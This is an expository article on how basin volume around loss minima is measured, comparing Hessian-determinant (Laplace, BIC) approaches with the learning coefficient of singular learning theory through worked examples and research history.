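# The learning coefficient and the Hessian determinant as measures of loss-basin volume

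## What basin volume is and why it was taken to matter

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers a little at a time to lower a loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the examples in its training set. A large network has a vast number of parameter settings that fit those examples perfectly but give different predictions on other inputs. Only some of these settings generalize, meaning that they predict well on new examples from the same source. Counting parameters does not distinguish the settings that generalize from those that don't. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, recalls that large networks reach zero training error even when pure noise replaces the labels, so they always have the capacity to memorize.

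The basin volume of a solution is the volume of the region of parameter space around it where the loss is nearly as low as at the solution itself. According to one long-standing explanation of generalization, solutions with larger basin volumes tend to generalize better. Researchers have measured basin volume either by how sharply the loss curves at the solution or by how fast the region shrinks as they tolerate less extra loss.

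### The loss and the region around a minimum

Take a network with d parameters, written together as w, and treat it as a probability model: for an input x it gives each possible output y a probability p(y|x,w). With n training samples, the training loss is the average negative log-likelihood,

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i|x_i,w),

which is low when the network gave high probability to the outputs that occurred. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, note that this form covers the usual losses of deep learning, mean squared error and cross-entropy among them. The population loss L(w) is the same average over the whole distribution that the samples came from. Nobody can compute it exactly for a real task, but it is the quantity that generalization is about.

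As a one-parameter example, suppose the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/2, and the model is a normal distribution with the same variance and mean w. The negative log-likelihood of a sample y is then (y − w)² plus a constant, and the population loss is w² plus a constant, with its minimum at w = 0. The training loss has the same shape, but its minimum is at the sample mean, which is typically within about 0.01 of zero for 10,000 samples.

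A minimum w* of the population loss L has a ball around it in which no parameter has a lower loss. The basin volume V(ε) is the volume of the set of parameters in that ball whose loss is less than L(w*) + ε. In the example, this condition is w² < ε, so the set is an interval of width 2ε^(1/2).

A second model centres its bell curve on w² instead of w. With the same data, the best parameter is still 0, and both models make identical predictions there. But the population loss is now w⁴, so the interval has width 2ε^(1/4). At ε = 0.0001, this width is 0.2, ten times the first model's 0.02.

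The losses w² and w⁴ also differ in curvature at the minimum. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues h_i are the curvatures along perpendicular directions. With one parameter, the Hessian is just the second derivative, which is 2 for w² and 12w² for w⁴. The latter is zero at the minimum.

In a real network such differences compound. A region twice as wide in each of d directions has 2^d times the volume, and for a million parameters that factor has about 300,000 digits. Hence everyone works with logarithms. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, give an idea of the scale. They asked how likely a random draw of starting weights would be to behave almost exactly like the trained Pythia 31M, a small language model, and estimated one chance in 10^(3.6×10^8). (Their region consists of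 networks whose output probabilities stay close to the trained network's, which is a stricter condition than low loss.)

Without the ball in the definition, a basin's volume could be infinite. Scherlis and Belrose found that this can happen when no image in a data set uses a certain pixel, because the weights attached to that pixel can then take any value without effect. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, add that performance on unseen data can vary across a single basin, which is another reason to prefer a local measure to a global one.

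### Fewer bits for a larger region

The first argument that volume matters came from minimum description length, which ranks models by the length of the message needed to transmit the data using them. Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), imagined a sender who knows the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender fits a network, then transmits its weights and corrections for its errors. If the weights take far fewer bits than the outputs they replace, the network has found some regularity in the data, and there is reason to expect it to hold for new data. Sending every weight to the same high precision would waste bits, because many weights can be well off their best value without adding much error.

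How many bits does an imprecise set of weights cost? Hinton and van Camp answered with a refund, the "bits back" argument. Applied to a basin, it runs as follows. The sender picks one point at random from the acceptable region and transmits it to a very fine precision, as one cell of volume t out of the whole ball. That takes log2(Vol(B)/t) bits, where Vol(B) is the volume of the ball. The receiver, who after the corrections has the complete training data, reruns the sender's learning algorithm, finds the same region, and reads off which random choice the sender made within it. That choice carried log2(V(ε)/t) bits of its own, which the sender could have used for some other message. Subtract the refund and t drops out:

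bits to specify the region = −log2( V(ε) / Vol(B) ).

If the ball is the interval from −1 to 1, the w² region at ε = 0.0001 fills a hundredth of it and takes 6.6 bits to specify. The w⁴ region at the same ε fills a tenth and takes 3.3 bits.

In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built a training method on this idea. For each solution, they considered a box in parameter space within which the error stays tolerable, and they added the negative logarithm of its volume to the training error as a penalty. They tested the method on a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, where the lowest possible error rate is 9.27%. Ten ordinarily trained networks had error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, while ten networks trained with the penalty were at most 0.25 points above it. The penalty also deactivated all but one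 of the hidden units, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the wide region and how much from the smaller network.

A counting argument, reviewed in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), also links volume to generalization. Suppose a learner draws weights at random until the network fits every training example. If each draw has probability p of producing the true function, the search ends on average after at most 1/p draws, so the learner has in effect chosen from a list of about 1/p candidates. In classical learning theory, the number of examples needed to choose reliably from a finite list is proportional to the logarithm of its length, which here is −log p. A function that occupies much of parameter space therefore takes few examples to learn. Unlike V(ε), which measures the volume around one minimum, p includes every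 parameter setting that computes the function, wherever it lies.

### More posterior probability for a larger region

The second argument is Bayesian. A prior φ(w) is a probability density that expresses which parameters are plausible before any data arrive; in the one-parameter example it could be uniform between −1 and 1. The posterior is the density after the data arrive, and by Bayes' rule it is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)). The constant that makes it add up to one is the evidence,

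Z_n = ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

the likelihood averaged over the prior, or in other words the probability that the model gave to the data before anyone chose a parameter. The free energy is −log Z_n, so a low free energy goes with high evidence.

The evidence depends on volume because of the exponential in the integral. A parameter keeps nearly its full weight if its loss exceeds the minimum by much less than 1/n, and contributes almost nothing if the excess is several times 1/n. The evidence is therefore roughly the likelihood at the best fit multiplied by the share of the prior that lies within ε = 1/n of the minimum. With 10,000 samples, 1/n is 0.0001, and the shares are a hundredth for w² and a tenth for w⁴, as before. Ignoring sampling noise, the exact integrals are 0.0089 and 0.091. Someone who initially believed equally in the two models would therefore come to favour the second by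 about ten to one, even though their best fits are equally good. Similarly, the posterior probability of two equally deep basins in one network divides roughly in proportion to their volumes.

MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), called the second factor the Occam factor and described it as the volume of parameter space accessible after the data arrive, divided by the volume accessible before. It penalizes models that need fine tuning. MacKay also pointed out that −log2 of the evidence is the length, in bits, of the ideal shortest message that encodes the data using the model, so the coding argument and the Bayesian one rest on the same quantity. (He saw no advantage in the coding version and recommended computing the evidence directly.)

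But ordinary training does not draw from a posterior, so the Bayesian argument does not directly show where gradient descent ends up. Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably does not sample from the posterior. They endorse a weaker claim, that training reaches different basins in proportion to their prior volume, and they report that overfit networks lie in smaller regions. Levine treats the link between the Bayesian geometry and the solutions that gradient descent selects as a central open question.

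Pakman and colleagues tested a related claim, that among all weight settings with zero training error, the ones that generalize well occupy most of the volume. Earlier experiments had conflicted. Random sampling with at most 32 training examples gave networks worse than trained ones, while density estimates made with more data supported the claim. Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights are all either +1 or −1, and a method from statistical physics that estimates how many settings reach each level of accuracy. With 30 handwritten digits to learn from, the typical setting of their basic network that fit the training data perfectly got 28.5% of the test digits right, against 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 digits, the two scored 75.0% and 88.5%. On pictures of clothing, the gap fell from 27.1 points to 9.1. So volume seems to account for more of the result as data accumulate,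 at least in small binary networks, but at 600 examples it still does not account for all of the optimizer's accuracy.

They also doubt that an explanation should start with volume. In their view, simplicity bias is more fundamental. The architecture maps far more parameter settings to simple functions than to complicated ones, and the large volume of good solutions follows from that. Calling volume the foundation is then either circular or ill-defined, because whether a solution generalizes depends on data outside the training set. The objection has less force against V(ε), which can be defined from the loss alone. But that definition doesn't establish a link between V(ε) and generalization, so the link needs an argument or an experiment.

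### Curvature or rate of shrinkage

Suppose volume does matter. Nobody can measure it directly in millions of dimensions, so one needs a summary of the basin's shape.

Curvature is the older measure. For a loss of (h/2)w², the region where the loss is at most ε has width 2(2/h)^(1/2) ε^(1/2), so the curvature h affects the constant but not the exponent of ε. With d parameters, all with positive curvature, V(ε) ≈ c ε^(d/2), where c depends on the product of the curvatures, which is the determinant of the Hessian. All such basins in a given network have the same exponent, so their volumes differ only in c. The Laplace approximation, which treats the loss near its minimum as a quadratic bowl, relies on this formula. For a loss of w⁴, h = 0 at the minimum, so the width formula gives an infinite width, but the true width at ε = 0.0001 is 0.2.

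The other choice is the exponent itself, which is essentially the learning coefficient. It is the number of extra bits needed to specify the region each time ε is halved. The w² region needs half a bit more, and the w⁴ region a quarter of a bit.

Which of these situations a network is in depends on whether the model is regular or singular, as defined in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012). A model is regular if different parameters always give different probability distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how strongly the model's distribution responds to small changes in the parameters. At the best parameter, it equals the Hessian of the population loss, provided the model can represent the true distribution exactly. A model that fails either condition is singular. The bell curve centred on w is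 regular, but the one centred on w² fails both conditions, because w and −w give the same curve and the Fisher information, 8w², is zero at the minimum.

Watanabe classes neural networks as singular models, along with most other models that have layers or hidden variables. Levine's example of a singular loss, a²b², shows how layers can make a model singular. This loss can arise from a network that multiplies a constant input of 1 by a weight a and then by a weight b, when the correct output is zero. The loss is minimal whenever either weight is zero, so the low-loss region runs along both axes. On the square where both weights are between −1 and 1, the region with loss below ε = 0.0001 has an area of about 0.22, compared with about 0.0003 for the regular loss a² + b².

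None of this settles which summary to use on a trained network, because the answer can change with the tolerance. The shallow bowl 0.01w² and the quartic w⁴ have equal widths at ε = 0.0001:

| Tolerance ε | Width for 0.01w² | Width for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

At small enough tolerances, the exponent always decides which region is larger. At larger tolerances, the constant can outweigh it. Lau and colleagues consider the exponent more significant, but grant that curvature can distinguish minima with equal exponents. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) extend the description-length argument to singular models and also find that degeneracy, rather than curvature, supplies the leading term as the number of samples grows. Scherlis and Belrose instead estimate the volume itself, at tolerances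 well away from zero.

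## Curvature as the measure of volume, 1978 to 1997

When the loss is a quadratic bowl, the constant c in V(ε) ≈ c ε^(d/2) has an exact value. Researchers in these two decades used that value and studied how much it matters compared with the number of parameters.

### The volume of a quadratic bowl

At a minimum w* the first derivatives of the loss are zero, so for small steps the excess loss is approximately ½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*). The Hessian H is symmetric, so its eigenvectors are perpendicular, and one can rotate the coordinates to line up with them without changing any volume. In the rotated coordinates u_1, …, u_d the cross terms disappear, and a parameter belongs to the basin if

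½(h_1u_1² + … + h_du_d²) < ε.

If every h_i is positive, this is the inside of an ellipsoid with half-width (2ε/h_i)^(1/2) along direction i. Stretching a ball of radius 1 by these half-widths produces the ellipsoid, so its volume is the ball's volume, π^(d/2)/Γ(d/2+1), times the product of the half-widths. (The gamma function Γ extends the factorial, with Γ(k+1) = k! for whole numbers k.) That product contains the square root of h_1h_2…h_d in its denominator, and the product of the eigenvalues is the determinant. Hence

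V(ε) = (2πε)^(d/2) / (Γ(d/2+1) √det H).

The two-parameter loss 2.5a² + 3ab + 2.5b² has a Hessian with 5 on the diagonal and 3 off it. The curvature is 8 in the direction a = b and 2 in the direction a = −b, so the determinant is 16. The region where the loss is at most ε = 0.0001 is an ellipse with half-widths 0.005 and 0.01, so its area is π × 0.005 × 0.01, or about 0.000157. The formula 2πε/√det gives the same area, 2π × 0.0001/4.

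A bowl with curvatures 16 and 1 has the same determinant as one with curvatures 8 and 2, and therefore the same area. But its largest eigenvalue is twice as big, and its trace is 17 instead of 10. It is sharper by both of these measures despite having the same area, so neither measures volume.

### The Laplace approximation

The evidence Z_n, the likelihood averaged over the prior, is usually an intractable integral. The Laplace approximation makes it tractable by putting a bowl in place of the loss. First, expand the training loss around its minimum ŵ, so that L_n(w) ≈ L_n(ŵ) + ½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ), where H is now the Hessian of the training loss at ŵ. Second, replace the prior density φ(w) by its value at ŵ, because it hardly changes over the narrow region that matters. This leaves

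Z_n ≈ exp(−nL_n(ŵ)) φ(ŵ) ∫ exp(−(n/2)(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ)) dw.

Third, let the integral run over all of space and rotate the coordinates as before. It splits into d separate bell-curve integrals, each equal to (2π/(nh_i))^(1/2), and their product is (2π/n)^(d/2)/√det H. Taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy:

−log Z_n ≈ nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det H − (d/2) log 2π − log φ(ŵ).

For the bell curve centred on w, the curvature is 2 and the prior density is ½. With 10,000 samples, the terms after the first correspond to a factor of 0.0089, which matches the exact integral.

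The Gaussian integral also equals Γ(d/2+1) times V(1/n). The factor Γ(d/2+1) depends only on d, so for two minima in the same network, the ratio of the integrals equals the ratio of the volumes.

Each step needs an assumption. The quadratic expansion needs a smooth loss and an invertible Hessian. Since ŵ is a minimum, invertibility means that every h_i is positive. If one h_i is zero, log det H is minus infinity and the formula is useless. Replacing φ(w) by φ(ŵ) needs a prior that is smooth and positive at ŵ. Extending the integral needs a minimum that lies well inside the parameter space and dominates any others. Balasubramanian, in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics* (1997), requires every other local minimum to be worse by at least a fixed margin.

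That last requirement is easy to relax, because the contributions of separate minima add up. When relabeling a model's parameters leaves the likelihood unchanged, MacKay multiplies the evidence by the number of equivalent copies of the minimum. Reordering the k hidden units of one layer, for example, gives k! copies.

The remaining assumption is that there are many samples, and the number needed can be large. In Balasubramanian's expansion, the first neglected terms are of order 1/n and involve the third and fourth derivatives of the loss. For the loss w² + w⁴, the first correction is 0.75/n, which is negligible. For 0.01w² + w⁴ it is 7,500/n, so 10,000 samples are not enough. The number of samples needed also depends on the number of parameters, d. Under the approximation, each direction adds 1/(2n) on average to the loss of a parameter vector drawn from the posterior, for a total of d/(2n).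 With a million parameters and 10,000 samples, the excess loss is 50 per sample, which is much too far above the minimum for the quadratic approximation to be reliable.

### Parameter count at order log n, curvature at constant order

The terms of the free energy grow at different rates as data accumulate. The misfit nL_n(ŵ) is generally proportional to n, the second term grows as log n, and the other three approach constants. Schwarz, in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model* (1978), kept only the first two. The problem was to choose the degree of a polynomial, say, or the number of past steps that a Markov chain should take into account. Maximum likelihood always chooses the largest model on offer. Schwarz's rule is to choose the model with the smallest value of

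BIC = nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n.

Schwarz's proof doesn't use the determinant. He assumed independent observations from an exponential family. In this class of distributions, the matrix of second derivatives is also the covariance matrix of certain statistics of the data, so it is positive definite. The competing models were linear subspaces of the parameter space, each with a prior density that was bounded and locally bounded away from zero.

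Near its peak, the log-likelihood lies between two round bowls, one with curvature greater than every eigenvalue and the other with curvature smaller than every eigenvalue. For a round bowl with curvature h in all d directions, the integral has a closed form, and the free energy is the misfit plus (d/2) log n minus (d/2) log(2π/h), apart from a term for the prior. Both bowls give the same (d/2) log n term, and their free energies differ only by a remainder that stays bounded as n grows, which Schwarz discarded. BIC therefore doesn't depend on the sizes of the curvatures, but they must all be positive.

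An extra parameter adds 4.6 to the penalty with 10,000 samples and 6.9 with a million. Raising one curvature a hundredfold adds 2.3 in either case. (Akaike's earlier criterion adds 1 per parameter regardless of sample size, which is less than BIC adds once there are at least eight samples.) But the determinant term is of "constant order" only in the sense that it doesn't grow with n. It is a sum over all d directions, so in a large model it can be as big as the parameter count's term at any sample size likely in practice.

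*Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (Rao, 2026) compared BIC with the exact evidence, which has a formula in linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. With six parameters and curvature in all six directions, BIC's error barely grew with log n. With fewer curved directions, the error did grow, because BIC's penalty still counted all six parameters.

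Schwarz saw it as an advantage that the two leading terms don't depend on the prior, since this makes the criterion valid outside Bayesian statistics too. But the determinant term is of the same order as log φ(ŵ), so anyone who wants to keep the curvature also has to choose a prior.

### Keeping the constant terms

MacKay kept all the terms in 1992. Under the Laplace approximation, the Occam factor is

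φ(ŵ) (2π)^(d/2) / √det A,

where A is the Hessian of minus the log posterior, which is nH if the prior is flat. MacKay suggests picturing a model as a set of interchangeable smaller models, all but one of which the data rule out. One divided by the size of the set is the Occam factor. For the bell curve centred on w, with 10,000 samples, the set has about 113 members.

A Gaussian prior gives a more informative version. Suppose that each weight has prior variance 1/α, so that the prior itself adds a curvature of α in every direction. For a model that is linear in its parameters, the calculation is exact. Apart from a penalty on the size of the fitted weights, direction i then costs ½ log(1 + nh_i/α), and a direction without curvature costs nothing. MacKay also defined the number of well-measured parameters,

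γ = Σ nh_i/(nh_i + α),

in which a direction counts as nearly 1 if the data determine it much more strongly than the prior does, and as nearly 0 in the opposite case. With α = 1 and 10,000 samples, two directions with curvatures 8 and 0.00001 give γ of about 1.09. Here, then, was a count of effective parameters that could be much smaller than d, although it depends on the prior and on the number of samples.

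MacKay tested this by fitting a curve to noisy points with 60 bump-shaped functions, where α controls the smoothness of the curve. At α = 6,000 the curve was too smooth to follow the data, and at very small values it followed the noise. The evidence peaked at α = 2.5, with a one-standard-deviation range of 1.3 to 5.0. The error on two separate test sets determined α less precisely, with minima spread over a wider range. In this case the volume term was useful in practice because it set the smoothness from the training data alone.

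A uniform prior over the parameters makes the evidence depend on how the model is parameterized, because a prior that is uniform in w is not uniform in w³. Balasubramanian proposed giving equal weight to all the distributions that a model can express, instead of all its parameters. This requires a way of counting distributions, which the ellipsoid formula provides. With n samples, the chance of mistaking one distribution for another falls roughly as exp(−nD), where D is the relative entropy between them. Distributions with D below κ/n are therefore practically indistinguishable, where κ depends on how much error one tolerates. For nearby parameters, D is approximately quadratic, and its Hessian is the Fisher information matrix J. The indistinguishable parameters therefore fill an ellipsoid with the volume derived above, with κ/n in place of ε and J in place of H.

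Where these ellipsoids are small, a given volume of parameter space holds more distinguishable distributions. Equal weight for each of them leads to a prior density of √det J(w)/T, where T is the integral of √det J over the whole parameter space. Statisticians know it as Jeffreys' prior. Putting it into the Laplace formula gives

−log Z_n ≈ nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n + ½ log(det H/det J) + log(T/(2π)^(d/2)).

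Balasubramanian reads the third term as a measure of robustness. It is low when the region of good fit is large compared with the region of indistinguishable distributions, meaning that many distributions in the model come close to the truth. The last term favours models that can express fewer distributions, so two models with the same number of parameters can differ in complexity. The coding literature had used only the first two terms, under the name stochastic complexity. Balasubramanian argues that adding the others would give shorter codes when data are finite.

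If the model can represent the true distribution exactly, H approaches J as data accumulate, and the third term goes to zero. A flat minimum then gains no advantage from its flatness, because Jeffreys' prior gives low density to regions where large changes in the parameters make little difference. The determinant does favour flat minima under a prior that is roughly uniform in the weights.

### Flat minima within one network

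Schwarz and MacKay compared models, whereas Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used volume to choose among the minima of a single network, first in their 1994 paper and then at greater length in *Flat Minima* (1997). In their description-length argument, specifying a weight with tolerance Δw_i takes about −log Δw_i bits.

To connect short descriptions with generalization, they compared the posterior after training with the ideal posterior, which a network would reach if it could learn from the whole true relation. They defined their overfitting error as the distance between the two. For this error to be small in a flat region, they had to assume that minima of the training error lie near peaks of the ideal posterior and that those peaks are not sharp. The second assumption is substantial because it means that the task has a solution that does not need finely tuned weights. For such a task, it makes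 sense to look for flat minima.

Their method did not compute a determinant. To estimate each Δw_i, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used the first derivatives of the network's outputs o_k, limited the total change in the outputs, and required every weight to contribute equally to it. The main term of the resulting penalty is

½ Σ_i log Σ_k (∂o_k/∂w_i)².

When a network fits its data closely under squared error, averaging the inner sums over the examples and doubling the result gives the diagonal entries of the Hessian. The penalty is therefore close to ½ log det H computed from the diagonal entries alone.

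The two-parameter example, where the diagonal entries multiply to 25 and the determinant is 16, shows what this loses. The largest box that fits inside the tilted ellipse, with sides parallel to the weight axes, has area 0.00005. Rotating the ellipse to line up with the axes doubles the area of the largest box to 0.0001, although the ellipse's own area stays the same. In return, the method takes time of the same order as ordinary backpropagation.

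Besides the noisy classification task, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tried to predict the German stock index in three set-ups, with 24, 228 and 320 training examples and at most 100 test examples. They scored each method by the price changes it confidently got right minus those it got wrong. Their method scored up to 63% better than the best of ordinary training, weight decay and a pruning technique. These are small tests of a training method, and they don't separate the effect of the solutions' volume from the penalty's other effects.

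When all the minima are quadratic bowls, the Laplace formula can compare them directly. *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023) applies it separately to a small ball around each minimum. This only requires each minimum to be regular locally. A strictly regular model cannot have two minima that both reproduce the true distribution, since different parameters give different distributions. Suppose that one minimum has determinant 16 and another has 0.16, with the same prior density at both. If the second has a training loss higher by 0.001, its tenfold advantage in volume gives it more posterior weight up to about 2,300 samples, after which the first has more because it fits better. Balasubramanian describes this kind of switch, from a robust solution to a more accurate one, as a phase transition.

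If the two training losses are equal, the second minimum stays ten times as probable as the first, whether there are a hundred samples or a hundred million, because both volumes shrink as ε^(d/2). Every minimum of a regular model has this exponent, so under a uniform prior, the relative probability of two minima that fit equally well depends only on their Hessian determinants.

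## Why the quadratic approximation fails at degenerate minima

The Hessian determinant can rank minima only where it is positive. At the minima of a neural network it is usually zero, because some changes to the weights leave the network's outputs unchanged. The loss is constant along such a change, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. People who use the Laplace approximation on networks know this. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) notes that the method relies heavily on a definite Hessian, which networks don't have in practice.

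A direction at a minimum is degenerate if the second derivative of the loss along it is zero. The loss may stay constant in that direction or rise more slowly than a quadratic, and these two cases affect the volume differently.

### Where the zero curvatures come from

With the most common activation function, the ReLU, a hidden unit outputs the sum of its weighted inputs and bias if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive factor therefore multiplies its output by the same factor, and dividing its outgoing weights by that factor cancels the change. Each unit thus gives rise to a curve of parameters that give the same network function. By differentiating along this curve, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, prove that the Hessian of the population loss is singular at every parameter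 that reproduces the true distribution, unless all the incoming weights and biases of the hidden units are zero. In their view, it is never appropriate to divide by the determinant at such a point.

The same reasoning applies to any continuous symmetry. According to *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025), each independent continuous symmetry forces a zero eigenvalue in the Hessian wherever the gradient vanishes. Swapping two hidden units is a discrete symmetry, so it creates separate copies of a minimum but no zero eigenvalue.

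Networks with smooth S-shaped activation functions don't have the rescaling symmetry, and their Hessian can be invertible. Fukumizu's *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons* shows that, for networks with one hidden layer, if every input has positive probability density, the Fisher information matrix is singular exactly when the network has a redundant hidden unit. A unit is redundant if its incoming weights are all zero, so that its output is constant; if its outgoing weights are all zero, so that it has no effect on the network's output; or if it duplicates another unit, with the same incoming weights and bias or with all their signs reversed. Removing the redundant units makes the matrix invertible without changing what the network computes.

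With these activation functions, degeneracy appears when the network is larger than the task requires. *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) describes the equivalent parameters of a network with one hidden unit too many. If two units are duplicates, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so the equivalent parameters form a straight line. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights and bias can take any values, so with L inputs the equivalent parameters form a flat sheet of L + 1 dimensions. If a unit's output is constant, its bias, its outgoing weight and the bias of the network's output can compensate for one another, so the equivalent parameters form a two-dimensional surface.

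These redundancies break different assumptions of the Laplace approximation:

- Swapping units breaks only the assumption that one minimum dominates, and counting the copies repairs it.
- Rescaling and duplication make the Hessian singular. They also break the assumption that the prior hardly changes over the region that matters, because that region now runs along a whole curve or line.
- A sheet of parameters with a unit switched off can cross a surface where the same unit is constant. At the crossing, the quadratic terms of the loss no longer describe the shape of the low-loss region, even approximately.

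In *Almost All Learning Machines are Singular*, Watanabe (2007) finds the same problem in mixtures of normal distributions, hidden Markov models, Boltzmann machines and other models. More data don't help, because the posterior of a singular model doesn't approach a normal distribution even as the number of samples goes to infinity.

Trained networks have far more tiny Hessian eigenvalues than exact symmetries can explain. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Arjevani (2026) points out that large sets of zero eigenvalues persist when samples outnumber parameters, and also in the Hessian of the population loss. A shortage of data therefore can't be the only other cause, though it could contribute, since with one output each sample adds at most one curved direction to the main part of the Hessian.

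*Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) traces most near-zero eigenvalues to symmetries that the activation function breaks only slightly. The paper evaluates the Hessian of a two-layer network with 460 weights at a perfect solution. Without an activation function, 400 eigenvalues were exactly zero. With the ReLU, the 20 that come from rescaling stayed at zero, 377 became small positive numbers, and three became large, like the other 60. A network of 410,880 weights, trained on standardized inputs to classify small photographs, had about 900 directions of high curvature. Nearly all its other directions lay close to the approximate symmetries.

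The quadratic approximation can be inaccurate even when a small positive curvature makes the determinant finite. The number of directions that behave as curved depends partly on the number of samples, as in MacKay's count of well-measured parameters.

### Isolated minima and smooth surfaces of minima

How well the Laplace approximation works depends on the shape of the set of minima. If the minima are isolated points with positive curvature in every direction, as when swapping units is the only way to get equivalent parameters, the approximation works at each minimum separately and the penalty is still (d/2) log n.

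If the minima form a smooth surface and the loss is curved in every direction that leaves it, the formula still works in those directions. Lau and colleagues call such models minimally singular, and mathematicians call the loss a Morse–Bott function. The Morse–Bott lemma gives local coordinates in which the excess loss is y_1² + … + y_r², where r is the rank of the Hessian. The remaining d − r coordinates run along the surface and don't affect the loss.

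Levine's two-weight network, for example, outputs ab. If the correct output is 1, the loss is (ab − 1)², and its minima form the curve ab = 1. The Hessian on this curve has eigenvalues 2(a² + b²) and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve, so each branch is minimally singular, with r = 1.

To find the evidence, integrate first across the surface and then along it. Each curved direction contributes a bell-curve integral, as before, and without sampling noise the result is

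Z_n ≈ exp(−nL(w*)) (2π/n)^(r/2) ∫ φ(w)/√(h_1 … h_r) dS,

where h_1, …, h_r are the nonzero curvatures at the point w and the integral runs over the surface of minima. The free energy is therefore nL(w*) + (r/2) log n plus a constant. The number of curved directions has replaced the number of parameters, and the curvatures have moved into the constant, averaged over the surface. Lau and colleagues infer that the posterior favours minima with few curved directions first, and lets curvature decide only among those with the same number.

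This also affects the volume measure that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used. Murfet and colleagues divide the basin volume by ε^(d/2), which in a regular model leaves a quantity that depends only on the curvatures. If r is less than d, minus the logarithm of the result is

((d − r)/2) log ε + ½ Σ log h_i,

up to a constant. It depends on the tolerance, so the curvatures alone can't say which of two minima with different r has the larger basin.

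Some networks have minima of this kind. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) shows that the regular part of the set of minima is Morse–Bott for one simple model of attention, the mechanism language models use to combine information from different words. For two-layer networks, *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) finds that some branches of the set of minima become Morse–Bott once there are enough samples, and proves that others do not.

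### Minima that are flat to higher order

The surface formula fails when the loss has zero curvature in some direction leading away from the set of minima. If the correct output in the two-weight example is 0 instead of 1, the loss is a²b² and the minima form two crossing lines. At a point on the a-axis, the curvature across the line is 2a², so the integrand is proportional to 1/|a| and the integral diverges at the crossing, although the true evidence is finite. Under a uniform prior on the square where both weights are between −1 and 1, the evidence falls as (log n)/√n. With 10,000 samples the penalty is 3.0 nats (units of the natural logarithm). It would be ½ log n, or 4.6 nats, if calculated from one curved direction, and 9.2 nats if calculated from two parameters.

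Lau and colleagues constructed an example in which an isolated point competes with a line. The loss is

(w_1 − 1)² (w_1² + w_2²)⁴,

which is zero on the line w_1 = 1 and at the origin. The line is minimally singular and costs ½ log n. Near the origin the loss is about r⁸, where r now stands for the distance from the origin, so the low-loss region is a disc of radius ε^(1/8) and area πε^(1/4). The cost there is only ¼ log n. Under a uniform prior with 10,000 samples, the neighbourhood of this single point has about ten times the posterior weight of the whole line.

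Counting directions cannot give the coefficient of ¼. Both curvatures at the origin are zero, so counting curved directions predicts no penalty. If we instead count directions that lead out of the set of minima, both qualify, and the predicted penalty is log n.

The same thing happens in a small network from *Evidence bounds in singular models*, by Bhattacharya, Pati and colleagues. For an input x between −1 and 1, the network computes a(e^(bx) − 1) + c(e^(dx) − 1), and the correct output is always zero. Its learning coefficient λ, the exponent of ε in the basin volume, is ¾, whereas a regular model with four parameters would have λ = 2.

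We can derive the value ¾ from how the loss grows near the point where a = c = 1 and b = d = 0. Changing a or c there has no effect. Raising both b and d by s changes the output by about 2sx, so the loss grows as s². Raising b by s while lowering d by s changes the output by only about s²x², so the loss grows as s⁴. The quadratic direction contributes ½ to the exponent and the quartic one ¼. Counting ½ for each curved direction would give ½, and counting ½ for each direction that leaves the surface of minima would give 1.

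### The evidence for a loss of w⁴

The size of these errors is easiest to see with one parameter. Let the loss be w⁴, as for the bell curve centred on w², let the prior be a standard normal distribution, and leave out sampling noise. Substituting w = u/n^(1/4) gives

∫ exp(−nw⁴) dw = n^(−1/4) ∫ exp(−u⁴) du ≈ 1.813 n^(−1/4).

With 10,000 samples this is 0.181. The prior density is 0.399 at zero and hardly changes over such a narrow region, so the evidence is about 0.072 times the best-fit likelihood. That is a penalty of 2.6 nats, of which ¼ log n accounts for 2.3.

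BIC charges ½ log n, or 4.6 nats, and so puts the evidence too low by a factor of seven. The Laplace formula in MacKay's version uses the Hessian of minus the log posterior. The loss contributes nothing to it at w = 0 and the prior contributes 1, which makes the Occam factor exactly 1. The formula charges nothing and puts the evidence too high by a factor of fourteen. (Without the prior's curvature, the estimate would be infinite.)

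| Samples | True penalty (nats) | BIC | Laplace with the Hessian at w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.8 | 6.9 | 0 |

So an account based on the quadratic approximation can err in either direction, and both errors grow with log n.
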